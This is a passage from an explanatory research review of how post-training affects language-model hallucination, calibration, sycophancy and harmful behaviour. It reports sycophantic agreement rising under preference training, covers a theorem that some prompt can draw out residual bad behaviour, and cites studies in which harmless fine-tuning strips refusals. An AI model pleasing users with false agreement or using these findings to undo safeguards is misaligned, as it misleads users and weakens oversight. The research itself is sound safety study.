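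Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on their 3,500 crowdsourced answers and got almost the same score, 35.2, so hundreds of times more data had made almost no difference on this test. Schulman had predicted that a small model trained on a larger one's answers would learn to make things up, because the larger model knows more. The Olmo 3 result is consistent with this prediction but doesn't test it directly.

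Preference training then nearly doubled the score. As with Recall Rewrite, much of this came from refusals, which rose from 9 to 200. But this time the number of supported claims also rose, even though the model wrote about fewer people, and the number of unsupported claims fell by about 40%. Gains were small on a broader test of 500 subjects from fields such as computing, finance and culture. The score there was 75.6 after SFT, 76.5 after preference training and 78.4 at the end.

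This fits Schulman's view that a model needs feedback on its own answers, or at least comparisons between answers, to learn when to decline to answer. But the cause is uncertain. Many of the preference pairs rank a large model's answer above a much smaller model's. If the larger model tended to admit that it had never heard of someone while the smaller one made up a biography, the pairs would have rewarded declining, but nobody has checked whether they did.

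Human reviewers might not have given the same signal, because they approve of, as Schulman put it, "what's convincing, what sounds right". A ranking also records only which answer is better, not by how much, so one false date in a long, otherwise accurate biography may go unpenalized.

Preference training also made Olmo 3 less reliable by increasing its sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that serves to please the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of such agreement more than doubled at this stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rise was smaller when the researchers trained it on only the preference pairs that a GPT model had judged. A request for a biography contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the scores above could improve while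 sycophancy got worse.

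## Mathematical arguments about errors that training leaves in place

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain errors must remain after training, whatever the model's size or design. The main result on false statements concerns pre-training, and a separate theorem covers harmful behaviour that fine-tuning has made rare.

### Sorting statements and writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that rarely writes errors would also be good at a task that looks easier, sorting true statements from errors. In this task, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. If the statements are hard to sort, the model must therefore also write errors.

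A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can act as a sorter by accepting the statements above some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their result is

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the cutoff and the share of the model's output that does.

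The proof considers the sorter's two kinds of mistake. If the sorter accepts some errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it must write them fairly often. If the sorter rejects many true statements from the training text and δ is small, a similar share of the model's own output also lies below the cutoff. True statements below the cutoff can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the sorting test.

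Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, and expect real text to produce more errors. Their bound is useful only if wrong statements greatly outnumber right ones and δ is small. They argue that pre-training keeps δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower its loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. The proof doesn't depend on the type of neural network or on predicting one token at a time.

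A model can be too weak to sort statements correctly. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't predict whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. For this two-way choice, a version of the bound gives an error rate of at least one half. Better models don't have this problem, but they can't infer a fact that follows no pattern and wasn't in their training data.

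### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays are facts of this kind. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of items appearing only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Here the share is 20%, so about one in five further birthday statements would be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates its training text will give dates for these people as often as the text does, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. About 20% of the birthdays it states will therefore be wrong.

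The model may remember all 200 of the birthdays it saw once. They matter because they indicate how many others it never saw.

The formal theorem needs far more than 1,000 statements. If N is the number of statements and s is the share that appear once, then with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same 20% share, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%, less δ, for a million statements and 18%, less δ, for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to s, so there is little room to strengthen the bound for large samples.

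The 20% figure assumes that users ask about subjects as often as those subjects appear in the training text. Users may ask about obscure people more or less often than that, so the figure is not a forecast for any chatbot. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the result that did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. They point out that a model which gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a falsehood, so the useful question is how often. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of their bound is uninformative when the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless a further assumption is made about the probabilities.

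A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output doesn't resemble the training text, so its δ is large. The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable for a calibrated base model, but it doesn't show this for a chatbot. Fine-tuning can reduce errors by making the model decline to answer where web text would have contained a date, and Gekhman and colleagues partly achieved this in their experiment with "I don't know" answers.

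The same reasoning should apply to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises the same kind of loss. The theorem therefore supports Schulman's advice to include demonstrations that express uncertainty, but it gives no reason to think that SFT must fail.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess after post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

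"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs w points, a guess earns p − w(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

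p > w/(1 + w).

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. On average, a model gains 0.2 points by answering when it is 80% sure and loses 0.2 when it is 70% sure. The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a threshold in every question. They think adding more hallucination tests would do little while all the other tests reward guessing.

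Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which version of a model scores higher. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on "I don't know" answers, it gave 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Under ordinary scoring, which has no such penalty, the version that always answers scores higher. The two versions tie when each wrong answer loses 0.2 points, and the cautious version scores higher with any larger penalty.

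The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the paper doesn't test whether a model trained under different scoring would hallucinate less. Benchmarks affect training mostly indirectly, when developers use them to choose which version of a model to keep. Scoring affects training more directly in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, if a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same reward. But Olmo 3 declined slightly more requests for biographies after reinforcement learning than before, so this incentive doesn't always make a model abstain less.

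### When a reviewer rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give an honest "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Human reviewers can rate it higher, but only if they notice that the wrong answer is wrong. A simple extension of the scoring argument shows how much noticing the error matters.

Suppose a reviewer compares a confident guess with "I don't know". The reviewer chooses the guess if it looks right and "I don't know" if they spot an error. If the guess is right with probability p, and the reviewer misses a share m of errors, the guess wins with probability

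q = p + m(1 − p).

Suppose also that the reward model can't tell right guesses from wrong ones. The reward-model loss is then lowest when the guess scores ln(q/(1 − q)) more than "I don't know". This lead is positive whenever q is above one half, so reinforcement learning will favour guessing when

p > (0.5 − m)/(1 − m).

A reviewer who catches every error rewards guesses that are more than 50% likely to be right. If the reviewer misses 20% of errors, that threshold falls to 37.5%, and at 40%, it falls to about 17%. A reviewer who misses half or more of the errors rewards any guess with some chance of being right.

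Some real reviewers will find "I don't know" unhelpful and choose an answer they suspect is wrong, which lowers the threshold further. Guidelines could raise it by asking reviewers to rate each answer separately and penalize invented facts heavily, which they can't do with a plain ranking.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Rewarding only the best guess also worsens calibration. Suppose that on some type of question the model can narrow the answer down to A or B, and A is right 60% of the time. Pre-training loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. If training instead rewards only right answers, the best policy is to say A every time. The model is then right 60% of the time, instead of the 52% it would get by sampling from the earlier probabilities, but it gives A a probability of 100%, so its probabilities can no longer be used to tell which answers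 are doubtful.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence in an answer and how often that answer is right. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the base model was well calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. The model's average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed and its TruthfulQA score rose considerably, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the decline. OpenAI did not report separate calibration results for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

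In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested open models on questions with no fixed options. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering were often underconfident in mathematics, so post-training is not the only cause of poor calibration.

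In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked base and post-trained versions of five models 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the average probability (geometric mean) of the answer's tokens, and calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

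| Model | Near-certain answers that were right: base | Post-trained | Calibration error: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 75% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 74% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 89% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 97% | 89% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 77% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Base models were nearly always right when they were nearly certain, but the post-trained versions were wrong in between a tenth and a quarter of such cases. Huang and colleagues emphasise that near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of this increase is because the post-trained models were nearly certain much more often, including when they were right. In repeated samples, the post-trained models gave the same wrong name for 68% of their near-certain errors, so asking again is not a reliable check.

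The chat format causes some of the overconfidence. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as their base versions, without the chat format, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They conclude that the changed parameters are the main cause, but their counts don't clearly support this. Llama 3 8B's near-certain errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the post-trained model with the chat format, but to 108 without it, so dropping the format removed about 85% of the increase. For Mistral 7B, it removed about half. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

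Researchers disagree about how much of the damage to calibration comes from SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that SFT should be fairly safe. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence reduces the SFT loss, so training should correct the mismatch. No such argument applies to preference training. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

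*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in a small Qwen model trained on identical data by different methods. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But on trivia and mathematics, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was blank, so the pairs never contrasted a right answer with a wrong one.

Other results are less favourable to SFT. Huang and colleagues followed one Llama 3.1 model through each training stage and found that SFT concentrated its probability on fewer possible answers, and that preference training then widened the leading answer's margin. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an analysis in which instruction tuning and model-written data were main causes of miscalibration. These findings can fit with Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for calibration, because it applies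 only to questions like those in the training data. A model fine-tuned on one kind of conversation may still be overconfident about obscure trivia.

The effect of fine-tuning on confidence also depends on the task and on when researchers measure it. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), supervised fine-tuning made token probabilities a much better guide to answer quality in translation and reading comprehension, but not in school mathematics. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) studied models that reason before answering. Reinforcement learning left their confidence poorly calibrated before the reasoning began, but gave the best signal of which finished answers to trust.

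A bad reward does not always ruin calibration quickly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance.

Huang and colleagues capped how far direct preference optimization (DPO) training could push the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one when the model was uncertain. This cut the errors the model made with near certainty by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. Most users never see token probabilities, so this would mainly help systems that use them to decide when to abstain or ask a person to check.

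### Harmful behaviour that stays possible

Making harmful answers rare may not be enough to prevent them. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model retains any tendency towards a bad behaviour, however small, some prompt will make that behaviour dominate.

They treat the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

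P = α P_bad + (1 − α) P_good.

The bad part's weight in the model, α, can be tiny but not zero. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the bad part's average score must stay at or below a fixed negative limit, whatever text comes before it. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, meaning that they keep giving clearly different probabilities to what comes next, however long the text becomes. If these conditions hold, some prompt brings the whole model's average score as close as one likes to that limit, or below it.

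The theorem guarantees that a prompt of a certain length is enough to produce the behaviour, and this length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the length, and making it a million times rarer adds twice as much. A fixed instruction at the start of every conversation also increases the length, but a long enough prompt can still produce the behaviour.

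The argument's weak point is its assumption that a chatbot's output distribution is a mixture of a bad part and the rest. Any distribution can be split in two mathematically, but a real chatbot may have no part that stays bad whatever text comes before it and stays distinct from the rest. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract such parts from a real model, so their experiments on Llama 2 used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad part. The chat model's behaviour was broadly consistent with the theory, which gives it some support, but the experiments covered only two behaviours in one family of models that is now obsolete.

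In these experiments, the bad and good parts appeared about five times as distinguishable in the chat model as in the base model. Under the theorem, a shorter prompt is enough to bring out the bad behaviour when the parts are easier to distinguish. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that preference training could make a behaviour rarer in ordinary use but easier to bring out deliberately.

The theorem covers a fixed model that users can influence only through text, so it doesn't apply to a separate filter that blocks harmful answers after the model has written them. It also concerns only whether a prompt that produces harmful answers exists, so a chatbot could meet all the theorem's conditions and still give harmful answers to almost none of the requests it receives.

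## Tests of whether fine-tuning removes unwanted behaviour or only suppresses it

Wolf and colleagues' theorem matters in practice only if a chatbot keeps some tendency towards harmful answers after training. Researchers have looked for that tendency inside fine-tuned networks. They have also trained safe models further on harmless material to see whether they still refuse harmful requests, and changed pre-training so that fine-tuning has less to suppress. Nearly all of this work concerns harmful answers, and it gives only hints about false ones.

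### Which words fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuned chatbot mostly picks the same words that its base model would. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured the overlap by having chatbots answer 1,000 requests, always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chatbot's token.

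When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model generated text, 77.7% of its tokens were the base model's most probable token, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. The chat model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, which had gone through SFT only, differed from their base models about as little.

The tokens that changed were mostly words like "However", "Here" and "cannot", along with apologies and safety warnings, and they clustered near the start of the answer. In an answer about Chihuahuas, most of the facts, including the breed's name, weight and length, matched the base model's first choices. Lin and colleagues see this as direct support for LIMA's claim that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. They also wrote a prompt with three example answers and general instructions. With this prompt and no fine-tuning,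 strong base models matched or beat fine-tuned ones on a test that covered helpfulness, factuality and safety.

Counting changed tokens understates the effect of fine-tuning. If someone asks for help with a burglary, the chatbot might write a 50-word refusal beginning "I cannot", where the base model might have begun with "First" and given advice. But once an answer starts with "I cannot help with", the base model will probably finish the refusal too, so almost every later word counts as unchanged. If only two of the 50 words count as changed, that is 4% of the answer, even though those two words determine whether the user gets a refusal or advice on burglary. The result is therefore better evidence about where fine-tuning acts than about how much it achieves. It also points to a weakness, since anything that restores the base model's first few words could also restore the harmful answer.

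The overlap is less reassuring for factual questions, because if most of the content words come from the base model, many of the mistakes probably do too. This fits the InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuning made the model more evasive about popular myths but no better at giving the correct explanation.

### Toxic components that survive preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of a network that produce toxic language and followed them through preference training. They applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to GPT-2 medium, an early model with 355 million parameters, without any SFT.

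The model's feed-forward layers contain about 98,000 units. Each unit adds a fixed vector v to the running calculation, multiplied by how active the unit is, m:

output of a layer = Σ mᵢvᵢ.

Each vector makes some words more probable and others less. The activity m depends on the text so far, so a unit whose vector makes insults more probable has no effect while it is inactive.

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on about 560,000 online comments to find the direction in the network's internal state that best separates toxic text from the rest. They picked the 128 vectors closest to that direction. One makes swearwords more likely, and another does the same for words like "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Subtracting a scaled copy of one vector as the model generated text lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that the vectors help cause toxic text.

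DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic vectors. They became less active because many tiny changes across the network had moved its internal state away from the regions that used to trigger them. Given the opening "You are such a piece of", the original model wrote a swearword and the trained one wrote "work". Lee and colleagues conclude that training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they restored the toxicity by reactivating the vectors.

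Their explanation turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set only the toxic units to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the drop came from small shifts across all the units. About half of the units shifted towards toxicity and half away from it, and the shifts away had a slightly larger combined effect. Setting four much larger groups of units to their post-DPO levels reproduced about 85% of the drop in Llama and all of it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

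The vectors barely changed in any of the four models, so that part of the original finding held up. But this is only weak evidence that the unwanted tendency survived. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what the presence of information in a network can prove. A chatbot has to represent insults somehow to recognise one and decline to repeat it. Fine-tuning also tends to change parameters only slightly, whatever it teaches, so a small change doesn't particularly suggest suppression. Lee and colleagues provided stronger evidence by switching the toxicity back on, but they did so in a small and obsolete model.

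### Where supervised fine-tuning changes the network

Neither of those studies examined SFT. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with versions of them that had gone through only SFT. At each layer, they scored how similarly the two represented the same texts, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. In a separate training run on a 13-billion-parameter model, the last layer's parameters changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

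One would expect this pattern if SFT mostly changes how a model turns its internal state into words. But Zhao and colleagues studied how models learn to follow instructions, not what happens to harmful behaviour. The layers nearest the output might also change most under any kind of training.

The largest changes aren't necessarily the useful ones. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of school mathematics problems when the researchers trained only a block of upper-middle layers, but 28% when they used the same technique on every layer. Training only the last fifth of the layers worked poorly.

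### Refusals after harmless training

Further training is a more direct test. Anyone who can retrain a model can usually deliberately remove its refusals by training it on a few harmful examples, but training on harmless data is more informative because the data contains no harmful answers to imitate.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used SFT to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, going through the examples five times. They either adjusted every parameter or used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones.

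| Further training on harmless examples | Harmful requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63.1% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 59.6% | 47.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 67.6% | 27.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 11.0% | 65.3% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 31.2% | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning all parameters on a hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the safety training. Meta's own version, without the extra refusals, went from answering 6.2% of harmful requests to answering 75.4%. The researchers also tried a Qwen model, a second instruction dataset and less safety training, and in every combination the model ended up answering between 60% and 86% of harmful requests.

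The last column shows a large loss of general ability, although Guo and colleagues emphasise that it declined only mildly while safety collapsed. The model's MMLU score fell 16 points after training on 100 examples. After 5,000, it was barely above 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Training this heavy does general damage, and the loss of refusals may have been only one part of that damage.

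The LoRA rows are better evidence because the model kept its general knowledge there and still came to answer 31% of harmful requests after 5,000 examples. The same training led the Qwen model to answer only 16.7%, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the model.

The refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. Starting the model's answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry" lowered harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harmful requests and had lost only the link between recognising them and refusing.

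The apology result is weaker support for this than it seems, because even a base model is likely to finish a refusal that has already begun. Ten examples of refusing might also teach a model to refuse too often, and multiple-choice exams like MMLU would not reveal this.

Guo and colleagues also examined the network's internal layers. After the harmless training, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. This was bound to work, because the final layer's state almost directly determines the next word. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the late layers contribute much of the change.

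### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, argue that training on ordinary instruction data, which consists of thousands of fulfilled requests, makes a model more likely to comply in general. Inside Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that separates complying from refusing. The two directions are nearly at right angles in the middle layers, so the network can represent a request as harmful without that determining whether it complies.

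After fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful and harmless prompts were still easy to tell apart inside the network, but the compliance score had clearly risen. The model's tendency to comply had changed much more than its ability to recognise harmful prompts, a pattern similar to that of Olmo 3 Instruct on disguised requests.

If this explanation is right, the examples that push a model hardest towards compliance should do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to sort two instruction datasets into riskier and safer examples, and report that the sorting worked on three models. Open-ended questions with long answers were the riskiest.

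Guo and colleagues got less encouraging results from choosing data carefully. They used an earlier method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. After training on these, a model with light safety training still answered 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after training on 100 random examples. With another selection method, one model did slightly worse than with random examples.

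*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters help little because the examples contain nothing toxic. Its method tracks how small parameter changes add up during training and drift in dangerous directions.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) stresses that the damage can appear suddenly. It cites experiments in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer hostile prompts after about five training steps on ordinary instructions. This is compatible with slow drift, which can cross a threshold abruptly. In another experiment the paper cites, altering a particular 3% of a model's parameters destroyed its safety, while altering a random 3% did almost nothing. If refusals depend on a small part of the network, that would help explain why so few examples can break or restore them.

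### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Some kinds of further training seem to do less harm. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. On average, SFT raised the share of harmful answers by 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.

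They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose a model has several possible ways of answering, r, each with its own success rate g(r). Ideal reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for straying from the original model, changes their probabilities to

new p(r) ∝ old p(r) × exp(g(r)/β).

Two ways of answering that succeed equally often keep the same relative probability, even if one is safer. If success at the task is unrelated to safety, the average level of safety shouldn't change. SFT can change that average, because it raises the probability of whatever the demonstrations contain.

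The averages hide an important detail. Only one of the reinforcement-learning models had the same starting point as the SFT models, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The rates below combine Cho and colleagues' five sets of harmful prompts, weighted by size:

| Model | Further training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | None | 9.8% |
| Cho and colleagues' model | Reinforcement learning | 13.8% |
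| OpenThinker | SFT | 25.0% |
| s1.1 | SFT | 44.1% |

On this fairer comparison, reinforcement learning did some damage, but much less than SFT. Across all six reinforcement-learning models, the average rate of answering harmful requests fell only because of two versions of a mathematics model that had started at about 60%. In the other four models, the rate rose by between 0.6 and 4 points, and with 1,418 prompts, a 4-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

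The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Other groups had made the two SFT models with their own data, and those models differ by 19 points, so the choice of demonstrations evidently matters a great deal. A cleaner experiment would train the same model on the same problems by both methods.

### The last text before fine-tuning

Two models can pass the same safety tests and then react differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They finished each copy's pre-training with 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusals,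 and the same DPO on general preference data.

After SFT, the copies were within about a point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. DPO then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. The gap was widest on unsafe prompts from XSTest, where the refusal rate fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points respectively. The safety text helped only when it came last. Prose about how AI systems ought to behave gave little or no protection.

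A safety test run straight after SFT can therefore miss a difference between two models. But the protection was modest and may not carry over to full-scale training. The 500 million tokens amounted to about 1% of the model's earlier pre-training. The effect almost vanished when Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which made the 500 million a far smaller share.

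### Marking unsafe text during pre-training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed much more of the pre-training text. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the milder unsafe ones to explain the risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into moral lessons based on those conversations.

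They also inserted a special marker at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of this data and gave them all SFT that included refusals. Straight afterwards, all of them appeared to resist harmful requests well. The researchers then trained them on school mathematics and tested them again:

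| Pre-training | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Markers during pre-training | about 8% |
| Ordinary data, markers only at fine-tuning | about 30% |

The rate of harmful compliance was about 8% when unsafe text was marked during pre-training, and nearly four times as high when it was marked only at fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that "post-hoc alignment methods do not amount to unlearning."

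The model with 30% compliance had ordinary pre-training, while the 8% figure seems to include the effects of the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral lessons, which had already reduced compliance to 20% without any markers. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from the search procedure, which works much like a filter. The model learns to flag unsafe text and the procedure avoids it, but the experiment does not show that the model has lost the ability to write such text.

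The model trained on only the safest pages did worst, which is evidence against deleting unsafe text as a solution. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues saw the same pattern in base models in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They used the same kinds of data and varied when they introduced the safety material during pre-training. With ordinary decoding, the safest base models were those trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of pre-training, with the safety material added after that. Models trained on safe text throughout were the least safe. With the search procedure, it was better to include the markers from the start.

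Training only on safe text may also reduce a model's knowledge. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the safety material from the start. But the evidence is mixed, because a model that got this material after 60% of pre-training scored 5.8%.

### Filtering and safety reflections

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, used invented drugs and effects to show how a model can learn harmful answers from safe text. They classed "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, because a patient may need to know it, but classed naming drug B to someone who wants to cause heart failure as harmful. They pre-trained models with only 135 million parameters on different versions of the data and taught them to refuse the harmful questions. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless material.

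A model pre-trained on data without any harmful statements still gave harmful answers to 43.2% of the harmful questions after the harmless fine-tuning. It had learned which effect each drug has, and it could use those facts in reverse. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings resulted in a higher rate of 62.0%. Leaving out every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9% because this also removed much of the useful medical knowledge.

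Li and colleagues' own method adds safety reflections to the pre-training text. After every few sentences, a classifier inserts a verdict of "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category, and an unsafe verdict ends the text. In the invented world, this reduced harmful answers to 2.2% and kept accuracy on safe questions at 75.0%. They also pre-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text. The model with reflections retained its refusals better than an ordinary one, including after harmless fine-tuning.

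Reflections don't remove any knowledge. The model with reflections had the same drug facts as the model that gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. It did better because it had learned to check its own text and stop, and it still did this after the later training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose parameters are public. Li and colleagues describe it as part of a line of work on suppressing specific capabilities, such as those that could contribute to biological risks. Suppressing specific capabilities is a more promising use of filtering than trying to remove everything unsafe, because a model can put together an insult from everyday words but can't easily work out a laboratory procedure it has never read. Filtering should therefore work best on specialised facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training and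 that few users need. Even then, a user or a search engine could supply the missing facts.

Filtering is also much less convenient than fine-tuning. A company can correct a bad policy cheaply by fine-tuning again, but correcting a mistake in a pre-training filter may require repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage.

### How far the claim about unlearning holds

The experiments with harmless training support a limited form of Maini and colleagues' claim. SFT can make a model refuse nearly every harmful request in a test without making those refusals last. The new training data contains no harmful answers, so a model that starts giving them after this training must already have had most of what it needed to write them.

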